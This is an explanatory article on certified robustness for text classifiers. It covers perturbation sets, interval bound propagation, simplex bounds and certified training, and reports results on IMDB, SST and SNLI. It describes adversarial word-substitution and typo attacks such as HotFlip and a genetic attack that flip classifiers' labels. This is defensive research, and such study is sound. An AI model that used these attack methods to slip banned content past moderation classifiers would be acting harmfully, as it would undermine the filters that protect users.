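# Certified robustness methods for text classifiers compared: interval, convex, zonotope and randomised approaches

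## What does a robustness certificate promise, and against which changes to a text?

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning research that produces proofs about how a trained model behaves when someone alters its input. For text, the model is usually a classifier, which assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Text classifiers filter spam, detect fraud, moderate posts and sort reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Anyone who wants a spam message delivered or a banned post published has a reason to look for a wording that the classifier mislabels, and such wordings are easy to find.

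Film reviews are the standard example. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained a neural network in the ordinary way on reviews from the film site IMDB. The network correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but the label changed to positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Any human reader would still consider the review negative. The altered review is an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for such examples is an attack.

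*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes text classification as starting with a preparation step that splits the text into words or word pieces (tokens) and pads or cuts it to a fixed length. An embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, which might be a list of 300 numbers. Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. The rest of the network turns these vectors into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. "Found" and "discovered" have similar but not identical embeddings, and the small difference can grow as it passes through the network until a different label scores highest and the prediction flips.

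Attackers can also misspell words or rewrite whole sentences. Zhang and colleagues point out that a spell checker catches many typos, and that paraphrasing tends to damage the meaning the attacker wants to preserve. Changing a few words avoids both problems, which is one reason most research on certificates for text concerns words.

### Why not test every variant?

The obvious defence is to try every permitted rewording and see whether the label changes, which works for short texts and small changes. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed up to three typos per sentence. Each character had one possible typo, a neighbouring key on an American keyboard. Their example, "you've seen them a million times", has 26 letters, so there are 26 ways to make one typo, 325 to make two and 2,600 to make three.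 A computer can check all 2,951 variants quickly.

The number of possible versions rises steeply with the length of the text and the number of changes allowed. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of single sentences from film reviews, a test sentence has at most 206 versions with up to one typo (counting the original), 21,116 with up to two and 1,436,026 with up to three. Synonym substitutions produce fewer versions, with maxima of 49, 674 and 5,136 under Huang and colleagues' synonym lists. In AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, two typos give up to 260,282 versions. A third would bring the longest item to about 62 million, and Huang and colleagues abandoned exhaustive testing for that case.

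All those figures assume a cap on the number of changes. Without a cap, the number of possible versions is the product of the number of options for each word. If 45 words in a review each have five permitted forms, the review has about 3 × 10³¹ versions. With the substitution lists that Jia and colleagues use, the median IMDB review has 10³¹ permitted versions, and the maximum is 10²⁷¹. A machine that classified a million versions per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to check every version of the median review.

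### What the proof establishes

A certificate replaces this search with an argument that covers all the versions at once. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the original text and $B(x)$ for the perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of $x$ that the certificate must cover. A certificate at $x$ proves that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x).$$

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes the same statement in the form software engineers use for proofs about programs. A precondition describes the permitted inputs, for instance every sentence made by swapping synonyms into "This movie is delightful". A postcondition describes the required output, in this case a positive label. The proof must show that every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition.

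The formula covers a single input, so a certificate for one review doesn't apply to another. The certified prediction can also be wrong, because the formula only requires it to stay the same. A classifier that calls a glowing review negative under every rewording still satisfies the formula.

Most methods prove robustness by computing a region that encloses every output the network can produce on $B(x)$, and usually some it cannot. If no output in this region gives a wrong label, no real output does either. Albarghouthi gives a small numerical example. If the score for "negative" stays between 0.1 and 0.2 across all permitted variants, and the score for "positive" between 0.3 and 0.4, then "positive" always wins and robustness is proved. If the computed range for "positive" is instead 0.15 to 0.4, the ranges overlap and the result is inconclusive. Some variant might flip the label, or the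 overlap might consist of score pairs that no actual text produces.

A method is sound if it never certifies an input whose predicted label some permitted variant would change, and complete if it certifies every input whose label no permitted variant would change. A certificate needs soundness to be a guarantee, so the methods keep it and mostly give up completeness. Exhaustive testing has both properties where it is feasible. Exact solvers also have both. They translate the network into a system of logical or integer constraints and search for a violation, but Huang and colleagues describe them as computationally demanding and hard to scale. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certification methods for neural networks in general, found that complete methods and the tighter deterministic ones could only handle networks up to the size common for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, while looser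 methods could handle larger networks.

The survey also separates deterministic from probabilistic guarantees. A deterministic certificate holds with certainty, although Albarghouthi mentions that proofs usually assume exact real numbers while computers round. Probabilistic certificates come from randomised smoothing and apply to a smoothed classifier, not to the model originally trained. That model, the base classifier, labels many randomly altered copies of the text, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes. A theorem converts the true vote shares into a guarantee, but nobody knows these exactly, so researchers estimate them from a sample. *CERT-ED* (2024), for example, deletes each token with a fixed probability, classifies what remains, repeats this many times and places confidence bounds on the shares.

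The probability refers to the sampling procedure, which at a confidence of 99.9% would produce a false certificate at most once in a thousand runs. It does not mean that one variant in a thousand changes the classifier's prediction. Unless the sample was highly unrepresentative, the guarantee covers every member of the perturbation set. At the time of its writing, *SoK* reported no known method that was both probabilistic and complete.

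### Four accuracies in a fixed order

To compare classifiers, researchers average over a test set, and the literature uses four different averages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every permitted perturbation, which is what one would like to know and usually cannot compute. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and for which a certificate exists. Attack accuracy is the share that it still gets right on the perturbations that a particular search procedure finds. They always come in this order:

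$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

Certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy, because a sound method certifies an input only if no variant in the perturbation set changes the prediction. Robust accuracy cannot exceed attack accuracy, because an attack tries only members of that set and so cannot succeed when none of them fools the classifier. Attack accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the set includes the unaltered text. This ordering requires all four accuracies to be measured with the same classifier, test inputs and perturbation set. With smoothing, the first inequality holds at the stated confidence.

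Robust accuracy is known closely when its two computable bounds, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, nearly meet. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network on IMDB with an objective that penalises the computed worst case. On 1,000 test reviews, its certified accuracy was 74.2% and its accuracy was 75.0% under a genetic attack, which keeps a population of 60 altered reviews and repeatedly mutates and combines them. Its robust accuracy therefore lies within a range of less than one point. The same architecture trained with random synonym swaps added to its data scored 0.3% certified and 35.2% under attack. Its robust accuracy could be almost anything in between, and a reader cannot tell from these figures alone whether the gap comes from a loose proof or a weak attack.

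Accuracy against an attack can greatly overstate a classifier's robustness. On SST with up to three typos, Huang and colleagues measured robust accuracy exactly by testing every allowed combination. They trained one network adversarially, feeding it the worst typos that an attack called HotFlip could find at each training step. This network scored 74.9% against HotFlip, but its robust accuracy was only 25.8%. HotFlip had therefore missed a damaging combination of typos for about half of all test sentences. For example, it failed to break the sentence about having seen them a million times, although the misspelling "sern" changes the predicted label from negative to positive. The network they trained for verification scored 73.1% both against HotFlip and in the exhaustive test. Its accuracy on unaltered text was lower, at 74.2% compared with 79.0% for the adversarially trained network.

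### Which changes belong to the set

Everything so far depends on $B(x)$, which papers define in different ways. The table applies each main definition to the text "a good film". Here $x_i$ is the word at position $i$, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $S(x,i)$ is the list of permitted words at position $i$, which always includes the original word. Suppose "good" has the synonym "fine", "film" has the synonym "movie", and "a" has none.

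| Perturbation set | Condition on the altered text $x'$ | A member for "a good film" |
|---|---|---|
| Every word replaceable by a synonym | $x'_i \in S(x,i)$ for every $i$ | "a fine movie" |
| At most $\delta$ synonym substitutions | the same, with $x'_i \neq x_i$ at no more than $\delta$ positions | "a fine film" ($\delta = 1$) |
| Any $k$ words replaced by anything | $x'_i \in V$, with $x'_i \neq x_i$ at no more than $k$ positions | "a bad film" ($k = 1$) |
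| Embedding ball | any vector $v$ with $\lVert v - e(x) \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$, where $e(x)$ is the embedding of $x$ | the vector for "good", shifted slightly |
| Insertion | $x$ with up to $m$ extra words at any positions | "a good long film" |
| Deletion | $x$ without up to $m$ of its words | "a film" |
| Reordering | $x' = x_{r_1} \dots x_{r_n}$, where $r_1, \dots, r_n$ rearranges $1, \dots, n$ | "a film good" |
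| Character edits | any of the text conditions above, with characters in place of words | "a goof film" |
| Edit distance | at most $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions lead from $x$ to $x'$ | "good film today" ($r = 2$) |

A certificate for a set of changes also covers every smaller set inside it, and robust accuracy never rises as the set grows. The full synonym set for "a good film" has four members, and the limit $\delta = 1$ removes "a fine movie" and leaves three. The capped set always lies inside the full one, and the two are equal once $\delta$ reaches the number of words that have synonyms. Huang and colleagues certify the capped set by enclosing it in a simplex, a solid whose corners come from single substitutions. Jia and colleagues certify the full set, as does *S-GBT* (2026), so the 2019 definition is still in use.

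Allowing any $k$ words to be replaced by any others is a much harsher condition than allowing the same number of synonym swaps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and $k = 1$, "a good film" has nearly 150,000 versions. These include every text with one synonym swapped, but also "a bad film", for which a sensible classifier should change its answer. This set contains the capped synonym set whenever $k \ge \delta$, but contains the full synonym set only if $k$ is at least the number of replaceable words. With $k = 1$, neither this set nor the full synonym set contains the other, because "a fine movie" changes two words and "a bad film" uses a word that is on none of the synonym lists.

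An embedding ball describes changes to embedding vectors instead of to the text, and permits any vector within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The distance can apply to one word's vector or to the whole sentence's, and is commonly measured in one of three ways. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest absolute change in any coordinate. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with "good" at (1, 2) and "fine" at (2, 4). The distance between them is 3 in $\ell_1$, about 2.24 in $\ell_2$ and 2 in $\ell_\infty$, so a ball of radius 2 around "good" includes "fine" only in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

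At equal radius, the $\ell_1$ ball lies inside the $\ell_2$ ball, which lies inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, and the differences are very large in realistic dimensions. With 300 coordinates, the corners of an $\ell_\infty$ ball are about 17 radii from its centre in straight-line distance, so a radius means almost nothing unless the norm is also given. A ball contains a synonym set once it is wide enough to reach the furthest permitted combination of synonyms, but it then also contains countless vectors that correspond to no text (the embedding gap).

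Insertions and deletions change the length of a text, so they fall outside every set defined by comparing texts position by position. Deleting the first word of a 200-word review moves each later word one place to the left, so nearly every position now holds a different word. Zhang and colleagues cite this inflated distance as one reason why certificates for substitutions do not directly extend to insertions and deletions. Reordering causes a milder form of the same problem. Swapping two neighbouring words changes only two positions, so "a film good" belongs to the any-$k$-words set for $k = 2$, but moving one word from the start of a long review to its end shifts every word in between.

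Edit distance handles such cases better. *AdaptDel* (2025) defines it as the smallest number of operations that turns one text into the other, where the allowed operations can be any subset of insertion, deletion and substitution. With substitutions alone, the texts within distance $r$ are exactly those of the any-$k$-words set with $k = r$. Allowing insertions and deletions as well enlarges the set to include every text that $r$ insertions or $r$ deletions can produce. Deleting "a" and appending "today" turns "a good film" into "good film today" in two edits, although the texts differ at all three positions. Moving a single word takes two edits however far it moves, but thoroughly shuffling a long review still takes a great many. *AdaptDel* counts edits in tokens, so changing one unusual word that the tokenizer splits into three tokens can take three edits.

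Typos raise no new mathematical problem for a model that reads characters, because the same definitions apply with letters in place of words. A synonym list doesn't cover typos for a model that reads words, because one wrong letter can produce a different known word ("goof" for "good") or a word outside the model's vocabulary.

Several of these sets have a size parameter ($\delta$, $k$, $\varepsilon$ or $r$). An input's certified radius is the largest size for which its certificate holds. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, falls as the size grows, so it can be plotted as a curve. *CluCERT* (2025) reports results for large language models this way, with the number of changed words as the size. A single certified accuracy with no stated size makes sense only for a set without a size parameter, such as the full synonym set.

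### Where the synonym lists come from

Formally, a claim that a classifier is robust to synonym substitution covers only the substitutions on a specified list. Jia and colleagues build their list by adapting a recipe from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues. For each word, they take the eight nearest neighbours in a space of counter-fitted vectors and discard any beyond a distance limit. Counter-fitting adjusts word vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Ordinary vectors need this adjustment because they place words like "good" and "bad" close together, since the two appear in similar sentences. The classifier itself uses different vectors, and the counter-fitted ones are used only to build the list.

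The second stage takes the context into account. A language model, which assigns probabilities to stretches of text, scores the original word together with the six words on either side, and then scores the same stretch with the substitute. The substitute $\tilde{x}_i$ stays on the list only if

$$\log P(x_{i-6}, \dots, \tilde{x}_i, \dots, x_{i+6}) \;\ge\; \log P(x_{i-6}, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_{i+6}) - 5.$$

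With natural logarithms, the altered stretch can be up to about 150 times less probable than the original, so the filter against nonsense is fairly lenient. Jia and colleagues leave it out during training so that the network learns to withstand the longer, unfiltered lists.

Jia and colleagues also made certification possible by fixing each word's list of allowed replacements from the original text and forbidding repeated replacement. These rules give the perturbation set a one-line definition, which a proof needs. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues had replaced words one at a time and recomputed the lists after each step, so one replacement could change which others were allowed, and a word replaced several times could end up with a quite different meaning.

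A shortcut that they tried and rejected shows how far such drift could go. The idea was to give all neighbouring words the same embedding, so that no swap could affect the classifier. But each neighbour has neighbours of its own, which would then have to share that embedding too. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, following these links put 19,122 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, so for almost half of the vocabulary the certificate covers no change.

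The lists also include poor substitutes. In Jia and colleagues' reviews, for example, the genetic attack replaced "worst" with "toughest" and "incredible" with "unthinkable", and it changed "how the did it" to "how the am it" in one review. A certificate has to cover these substitutions too, which makes certification harder without protecting anyone from a plausible attacker.

Other teams use different synonym lists. Huang and colleagues took pairs from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and kept those whose part of speech matched. *CluCERT* starts from the dictionary-like database WordNet and adds embedding neighbours and specialist vocabularies. Two papers can therefore both report certified accuracy against synonym substitution on the same test set while proving robustness to different sets of substitutions, and a shorter list makes for a higher score.

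Once the set is fixed, the four families of methods differ in how they analyse it. Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit in the network, and certifies the text if the lower bound on the winning label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score. Convex relaxations enclose each non-linear operation between simple functions of its inputs, usually linear ones, so that the bounds on the scores retain some of their dependence on the network's input. Zonotope methods write the possible values at each layer as a centre plus shared noise symbols, which record how quantities vary together. Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's interior. It classifies many randomly altered copies of the text and uses the size of the majority to calculate how large a change is guaranteed not to alter the result of the vote.

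## How do interval bounds certify a text classifier?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes lower and upper bounds for each layer of a network, from input to output, using the bounds of the previous layer. Albarghouthi notes that scientists used interval arithmetic to track measurement errors before computer science existed, and that it was first used to verify neural networks in 2018. Huang et al. and Jia et al. applied it to text a year later.

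### From a synonym list to a box

IBP was designed for images, where an attacker can shift each pixel's brightness a little up or down and an interval describes the possibilities exactly. A synonym list is a handful of separate points in embedding space, so the first step is to enclose them. Let $\phi(w)_j$ be coordinate $j$ of the embedding of word $w$. For position $i$ in the text, Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over the permitted words:

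$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j.$$

These intervals form a box with sides parallel to the axes. If "good" is at (1, 2) and "fine" is at (2, 4), the box runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 2 to 4 in the second. It contains both words, but also points such as (1, 4) and (2, 2) that correspond to no word. Each position in the text has its own box, so a 200-word review with 300-coordinate embeddings starts as 60,000 intervals. Other researchers have adapted interval bounds to word deletion and, for recurrent networks, to user-defined edits.

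### Carrying the bounds through the layers

Most of the arithmetic in a network is affine: a unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant. Convolutions and averages are affine too. For $z = \sum_j a_j x_j + b$, with each $x_j$ between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, the exact range is

$$z \in [\mu - r,\ \mu + r], \qquad \mu = \sum_j a_j \frac{\ell_j + u_j}{2} + b, \qquad r = \sum_j |a_j| \frac{u_j - \ell_j}{2}.$$

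The centre of the box goes through the layer as usual, and the half-widths go through with each weight replaced by its absolute value. Suppose a unit computes $3x_1 - x_2$ on the box around "good" and "fine". The centre (1.5, 3) gives 1.5 and the half-widths (0.5, 1) give 2.5, so the unit's range is $[-1, 4]$. This range is exact for the box, although the two words themselves produce only 1 and 2.

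Activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never decrease when their input increases. For any such function $\sigma$, the output range is $[\sigma(\ell), \sigma(u)]$, so ReLU turns $[-1, 4]$ into $[0, 4]$. These two rules are enough for simple feedforward and convolutional networks.

Jia and colleagues added rules for two further operations, because many text models need them. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates an internal state, multiplies pairs of computed values to decide what to keep and what to forget. The extremes of a product always occur at the ends of the two ranges, so it suffices to try four combinations:

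$$z_1 z_2 \in \big[\min C,\ \max C\big], \qquad C = \{\ell_1\ell_2,\ \ell_1u_2,\ u_1\ell_2,\ u_1u_2\}.$$

For $[-1, 2]$ and $[3, 4]$ the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, and the range is $[-4, 8]$. Attention layers, which let a model weigh words against one another, compute sums of such products and then apply softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. The weight on item $c$ is greatest when its own score is as high as possible and all other scores are as low as possible:

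$$u^{\text{softmax}}_c = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad \ell^{\text{softmax}}_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{e^{\ell_c} + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{u_j}}.$$

If two scores can each lie between 0 and 1, interval bounds give both weights the range 0.27 to 0.73. Each range is correct by itself, but together they allow both weights to be 0.73, which is impossible because the weights must add up to 1.

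Interval bounds certify a prediction if the lower bound on the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score. If the model has a single output score whose sign decides the label, as in Jia and colleagues' review classifiers, the score's range must not include zero. A sharper test directly bounds the margin, which is the correct label's score minus another label's. If the correct label's score is $3h$, the other score is $2h$, and $h$ lies between 1 and 2, the ranges $[3, 6]$ and $[2, 4]$ overlap, but the margin is $h$, which is at least 1.

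### Why a robust network can fail the test

A network with two inputs is enough to show what intervals lose. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \text{margin} = h_1 + h_2 + 3.$$

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives a margin of $2x_1 + 3$, so its true range is $[1, 5]$. The margin is always positive, so the network is robust. IBP computes $[-2, 2]$ for both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and adding these ranges to 3 gives $[-1, 7]$. The lower bound is negative, so IBP does not certify the network.

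The margin of −1 cannot occur, because it would require both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to equal −2. When $h_1 = -2$, both inputs are −1, so $h_2 = 0$. IBP stores a range for each unit but does not track how the units vary together through their shared inputs, so it allows for every combination of values within those ranges. Albarghouthi gives a smaller example, a network that adds $x$ to $-x$. The answer is always 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 the interval method returns $[-1, 1]$.

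The loss compounds with depth. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ feed into another layer that again takes the sum and the difference, the results are $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, whose true range is $[-2, 2]$, but IBP gives $[-4, 4]$. Each further pair of layers doubles the true range and quadruples the computed one, so after ten layers the computed range is 32 times too wide. Multiplying out the layers in advance would avoid this, but only because the example has no activation functions between them. Huang and colleagues used only shallow networks and expected the bounds to loosen in deeper ones. Jia and colleagues suspected the same of LSTMs, where the first word of a long review passes through hundreds of steps before it reaches the output.

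A loose interval can still certify a network if its lower bound is above zero. If the constant in the example were 5 instead of 3, IBP would compute $[1, 9]$ and certify the network. Albarghouthi reports a related theoretical result that for any robust network, there is an arbitrarily similar one that intervals can prove robust. The known construction is probably exponential in size, so nobody can use it directly, but the result suggests looking for networks that suit the proof method.

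### Training a network to pass

Certified training looks for such networks by making the computed worst case part of what the network learns to minimise. The loss measures how badly a prediction misses the correct label. Because the loss is itself a function of the output scores, IBP can bound it too. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture,

$$(1 - \kappa)\, L(x, y) + \kappa\, \overline{L}(x, y),$$

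where $L$ is the ordinary loss on the original text and $\overline{L}$ is the upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set. All the interval rules are differentiable almost everywhere, so the usual gradient-based training works without an attack in the loop. Jia and colleagues set the final weight $\kappa$ to 0.8 for film reviews. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of mixture but attach $\kappa$ to the ordinary loss. In the notation above, their weight on the worst case rises from 0 to 0.75.

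At the start of training the full boxes produce very wide bounds, and the network learns poorly from them. Jia and colleagues therefore begin with boxes shrunk to a point at the original word and widen them gradually:

$$\ell_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j - \varepsilon\,(\phi(x_i)_j - \ell_{ij}), \qquad u_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j + \varepsilon\,(u_{ij} - \phi(x_i)_j),$$

with $\varepsilon$ increasing from 0 to 1 over 20 to 50 passes through the training data, depending on the model. They also tried using full boxes from the beginning. On 1,000 development reviews from IMDB, the certified accuracy of a convolutional network (CNN) fell from 72.5% to 67.6%, and that of an LSTM from 62.5% to 43.7%. The schedule for $\kappa$ matters as well. When they kept both $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ at their final values throughout, the LSTM lost only half a point, although the CNN dropped to 65.3%. Gradual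 boxes with a constant $\kappa$ gave the best result for each of the models they tested on reviews.

The network also has to learn embeddings that fit into small boxes. Jia and colleagues start from GloVe, a published set of word vectors, and pass each one through a trainable layer, $\phi(w) = \text{ReLU}(g(\phi^{\text{pre}}(w)))$, before drawing the box. Drawing the box before this layer can make the bounds much wider. For example, the unit $3x_1 - x_2$ gives 1 for "good" and 2 for "fine", so the box around these values has width 1. Drawing the box first and then applying the unit gives $[-1, 4]$, which is five times as wide. Without the extra layer, or with the box drawn before it, Jia and colleagues could not get a CNN above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set.

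The trainable layer shrank the box for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours when the CNN had certified training, compared with 54.5% when it had ordinary training. Box size was measured relative to the spread of each coordinate across the vocabulary.

The synonym lists come from a 50,000-word vocabulary, and Jia and colleagues delete all other words from the reviews. An attacker cannot replace those words, so certified training would otherwise reward a network for basing its predictions on them. Some of this incentive must remain, because nearly half the words in the vocabulary have no permitted substitutes either.

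### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues tested three architectures on IMDB, namely a CNN, an LSTM and a bag-of-words model that averages word vectors. They also used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the SNLI tests, the attacker can alter only the second sentence. One SNLI model sums word vectors, and the other, decomposable attention, compares the words of the two sentences. Each cell in the table gives certified accuracy followed by accuracy under the genetic attack, in per cent, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two numbers.

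| Task and model | Standard training | Random synonym swaps added | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 0.8 to 9.6 | 3.5 to 34.6 | 68.9 to 70.5 |
| IMDB, CNN | 0.1 to 7.9 | 0.3 to 35.2 | 74.2 to 75.0 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0 to 6.9 | 0.0 to 33.0 | 63.0 to 64.7 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 2.3 to 40.5 | 7.7 to 68.5 | 72.7 to 75.0 |
| SNLI, decomposable attention | 1.4 to 40.3 | 1.4 to 70.8 | 72.4 to 73.7 |

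Certified training narrows the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack to less than three points in every row. On IMDB, it also makes models far more robust than training with random swaps does, because a few sampled variants cover almost none of the large perturbation set. On SNLI, where sentences are short, random swaps come within seven points of certified training in accuracy under attack, but they don't produce a network that IBP can verify. A standard SNLI model withstands the attack on about 40% of the test pairs, but IBP certifies only about 2%.

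The LSTM's certified accuracy is 11 points below the CNN's. This is consistent with the worry about long chains of computation, but they don't make certification impossible. Jia and colleagues built an artificial task in which an LSTM must detect whether the first and last words of a sequence are the same, while an attacker can replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The network reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, but the training sequences had only 3 to 10 words, and the network needed 50 passes of ordinary training before the worst-case loss was added.

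Robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered text. The CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB drops from 89% to 81%, and the SNLI bag-of-words model's drops from 83% to 79%. The CNN is certified on 74.2% of reviews and correct on roughly 81%, so most of its remaining errors are misclassified unaltered reviews rather than the result of attacks or loose proofs. Even on its training reviews it scores only 86%, below the ordinary CNN's score on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

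The remaining errors are also milder. When the attack succeeded against the certified CNN, the network's confidence had usually been low beforehand. Its confidence in the correct label had exceeded 70% in just 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN. Successful attacks on the certified network almost always changed only a couple of words, and changing more rarely helped when that was not enough.

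### When the attacker can change only a few symbols

The boxes suit an attacker who can replace every word. Huang and colleagues allow at most $\delta$ substitutions, and a box is wasteful in that case because it includes texts in which all the words have changed at once. They use a simplex instead. Let $\mathbf{x}_0$ be the embedding of the whole original text and $\mathbf{p}^{(1)}, \dots, \mathbf{p}^{(M)}$ the embeddings of all the texts that differ from it by one substitution. The corners of the simplex are $\mathbf{x}_0$ and the points

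$$\mathbf{z}^{(m)} = \mathbf{x}_0 + \delta\,(\mathbf{p}^{(m)} - \mathbf{x}_0), \qquad m = 1, \dots, M.$$

Each single substitution gives a corner of the simplex, at $\mathbf{x}_0$ plus $\delta$ times the change in the embedding. If a word's embedding doesn't depend on the neighbouring words, substitutions at different positions change separate parts of the text's embedding. A text with $\delta$ such substitutions therefore lies at $\mathbf{x}_0$ plus the sum of the individual changes. This point is the average of the $\delta$ corresponding corners, so it lies inside the simplex. With fewer substitutions, $\mathbf{x}_0$ takes the remaining weight in the average.

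The number of corners grows only with the number of single substitutions, however large $\delta$ is. Huang and colleagues send every corner through the first layer and record the minimum and maximum for each unit. These bounds are exact for the simplex when the layer is affine with a monotone activation. They propagate ordinary intervals from the second layer on.

How much the simplex helps depends on the text. Suppose a first-layer unit takes ten words as input, each with one substitute that would raise the unit's value by 1. With $\delta = 3$, the true maximum increase is 3. The simplex bound is also 3, while the box bound is 10. If one of the substitutes raises the value by 5 instead, the true maximum is 7, but the simplex bound is 15 because it triples the largest single effect. The box bound is 14. A text with one very influential word can therefore be harder to certify with the simplex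 than with the box.

Huang and colleagues measured exact robust accuracy on short texts by exhaustive testing. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. The SST columns cover up to three substitutions and the AG News column up to two.

| Training | SST, typos | SST, synonyms | AG News, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8 / 10.3 | 84.8 / 69.8 | 89.5 / 65.1 |
| Random variants added | 79.8 / 13.7 | 85.4 / 71.6 | 88.4 / 72.0 |
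| Adversarial | 79.0 / 25.8 | 85.0 / 74.6 | 90.5 / 81.6 |
| Certified | 74.2 / 73.1 | 81.7 / 76.5 | 87.6 / 87.1 |

Certified training has its largest advantage over adversarial training for typos on SST. For synonyms, the advantage shrinks to 1.9 points, and clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower. Much of the difference arises because an SST sentence has far fewer synonym variants than typo variants, and an attack used during training finds a much larger share of the variants that fool the classifier when there are few. A developer who faces only a few substitutions from a short synonym list therefore gains little robust accuracy from certified training. The main benefit is then a proof of robustness for texts too long to check exhaustively.

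The interval bounds were very loose for networks without certified training. Huang and colleagues suspected that the corners of the simplex were too far apart, because GloVe does not reliably place synonyms close together. They repeated the synonym experiment with counter-fitted embeddings. IBP could then verify up to 33.2% more examples, with the largest increase for a standard network and one substitution. Exact robust accuracy also improved, and clean accuracy fell slightly.

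### Training the embeddings for the proof

If closer synonyms make proofs easier, one can train the embeddings for that purpose. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, start from the way interval widths grow. An affine layer multiplies the widths by the absolute values of its weights, and an activation function multiplies them by at most its steepest slope. The width at the output is therefore at most a constant times the width of the widest input box. For each word $x$ they penalise

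$$d_{\text{bound}}(x) = \Big\lVert \max_{x' \in S(x)} \lvert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rvert \Big\rVert_1,$$

where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. On its own this penalty would collapse the vocabulary, because chains of synonyms connect words with opposite meanings. A second term pushes each word away from randomly chosen other words until they are a set distance apart.

Combined with IBP training, these embeddings raised the certified accuracy of a CNN from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on Yelp reviews, and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2, a two-label version of SST. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm in place of $\ell_1$, certified accuracy on IMDB was only 60.60%, because the $\ell_\infty$ norm penalises only the widest side of each box.

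Much of the certified robustness comes from the embeddings, even without a worst-case loss. The CNN reached 72.37% on IMDB after one pass of ordinary training on top of them. Further ordinary training lowered the figure, probably because it doesn't keep the weights small, so the constant in the width bound can grow with them. The embeddings also helped when Wang and colleagues hid part of each synonym list during training and certified against the full list. As they hid more synonyms, results for plain IBP training worsened quickly, while those for ordinary training on the new embeddings stayed fairly stable. Their method has not carried over to BERT, a large pre-trained language model, because interval bounds become too loose in its attention layers.

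Wang and colleagues list Jia and colleagues' CNN at 67.83% certified on IMDB, although the original paper gives 74.2% on its sample of 1,000 reviews. Wang and colleagues' own IBP baseline scores 76.73% certified but 74.90% under the genetic attack. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack on the same reviews, but they ran the attack on a random sample of 1,000. Chance alone can easily shift such a figure by a point or two, so small differences between papers on this benchmark mean little.

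### Bounding derivatives instead of values

The most recent work moves away from intervals on each unit. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, bound how strongly each output can react to each input. Their growth bound matrix $\mathcal{M}$ has an entry $\mathcal{M}_{ij}$ at least as large as the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, in absolute value, anywhere in the input domain. If an edit shifts the input by $\delta_j$ in each coordinate $j$, output $i$ can move by at most

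$$\sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

Training adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss, which makes the network's output less sensitive to changes in its input. The matrix has been derived for CNNs and for single steps of an LSTM and of S4, a newer type of sequence model. A step of S4 is linear, so its matrix follows directly from the weights. Extending a one-step bound to a whole review leads to the same difficulty as before. In the two-input example, multiplying the layers' matrices of absolute weights gives a margin of $3 \pm 4$, exactly the interval result.

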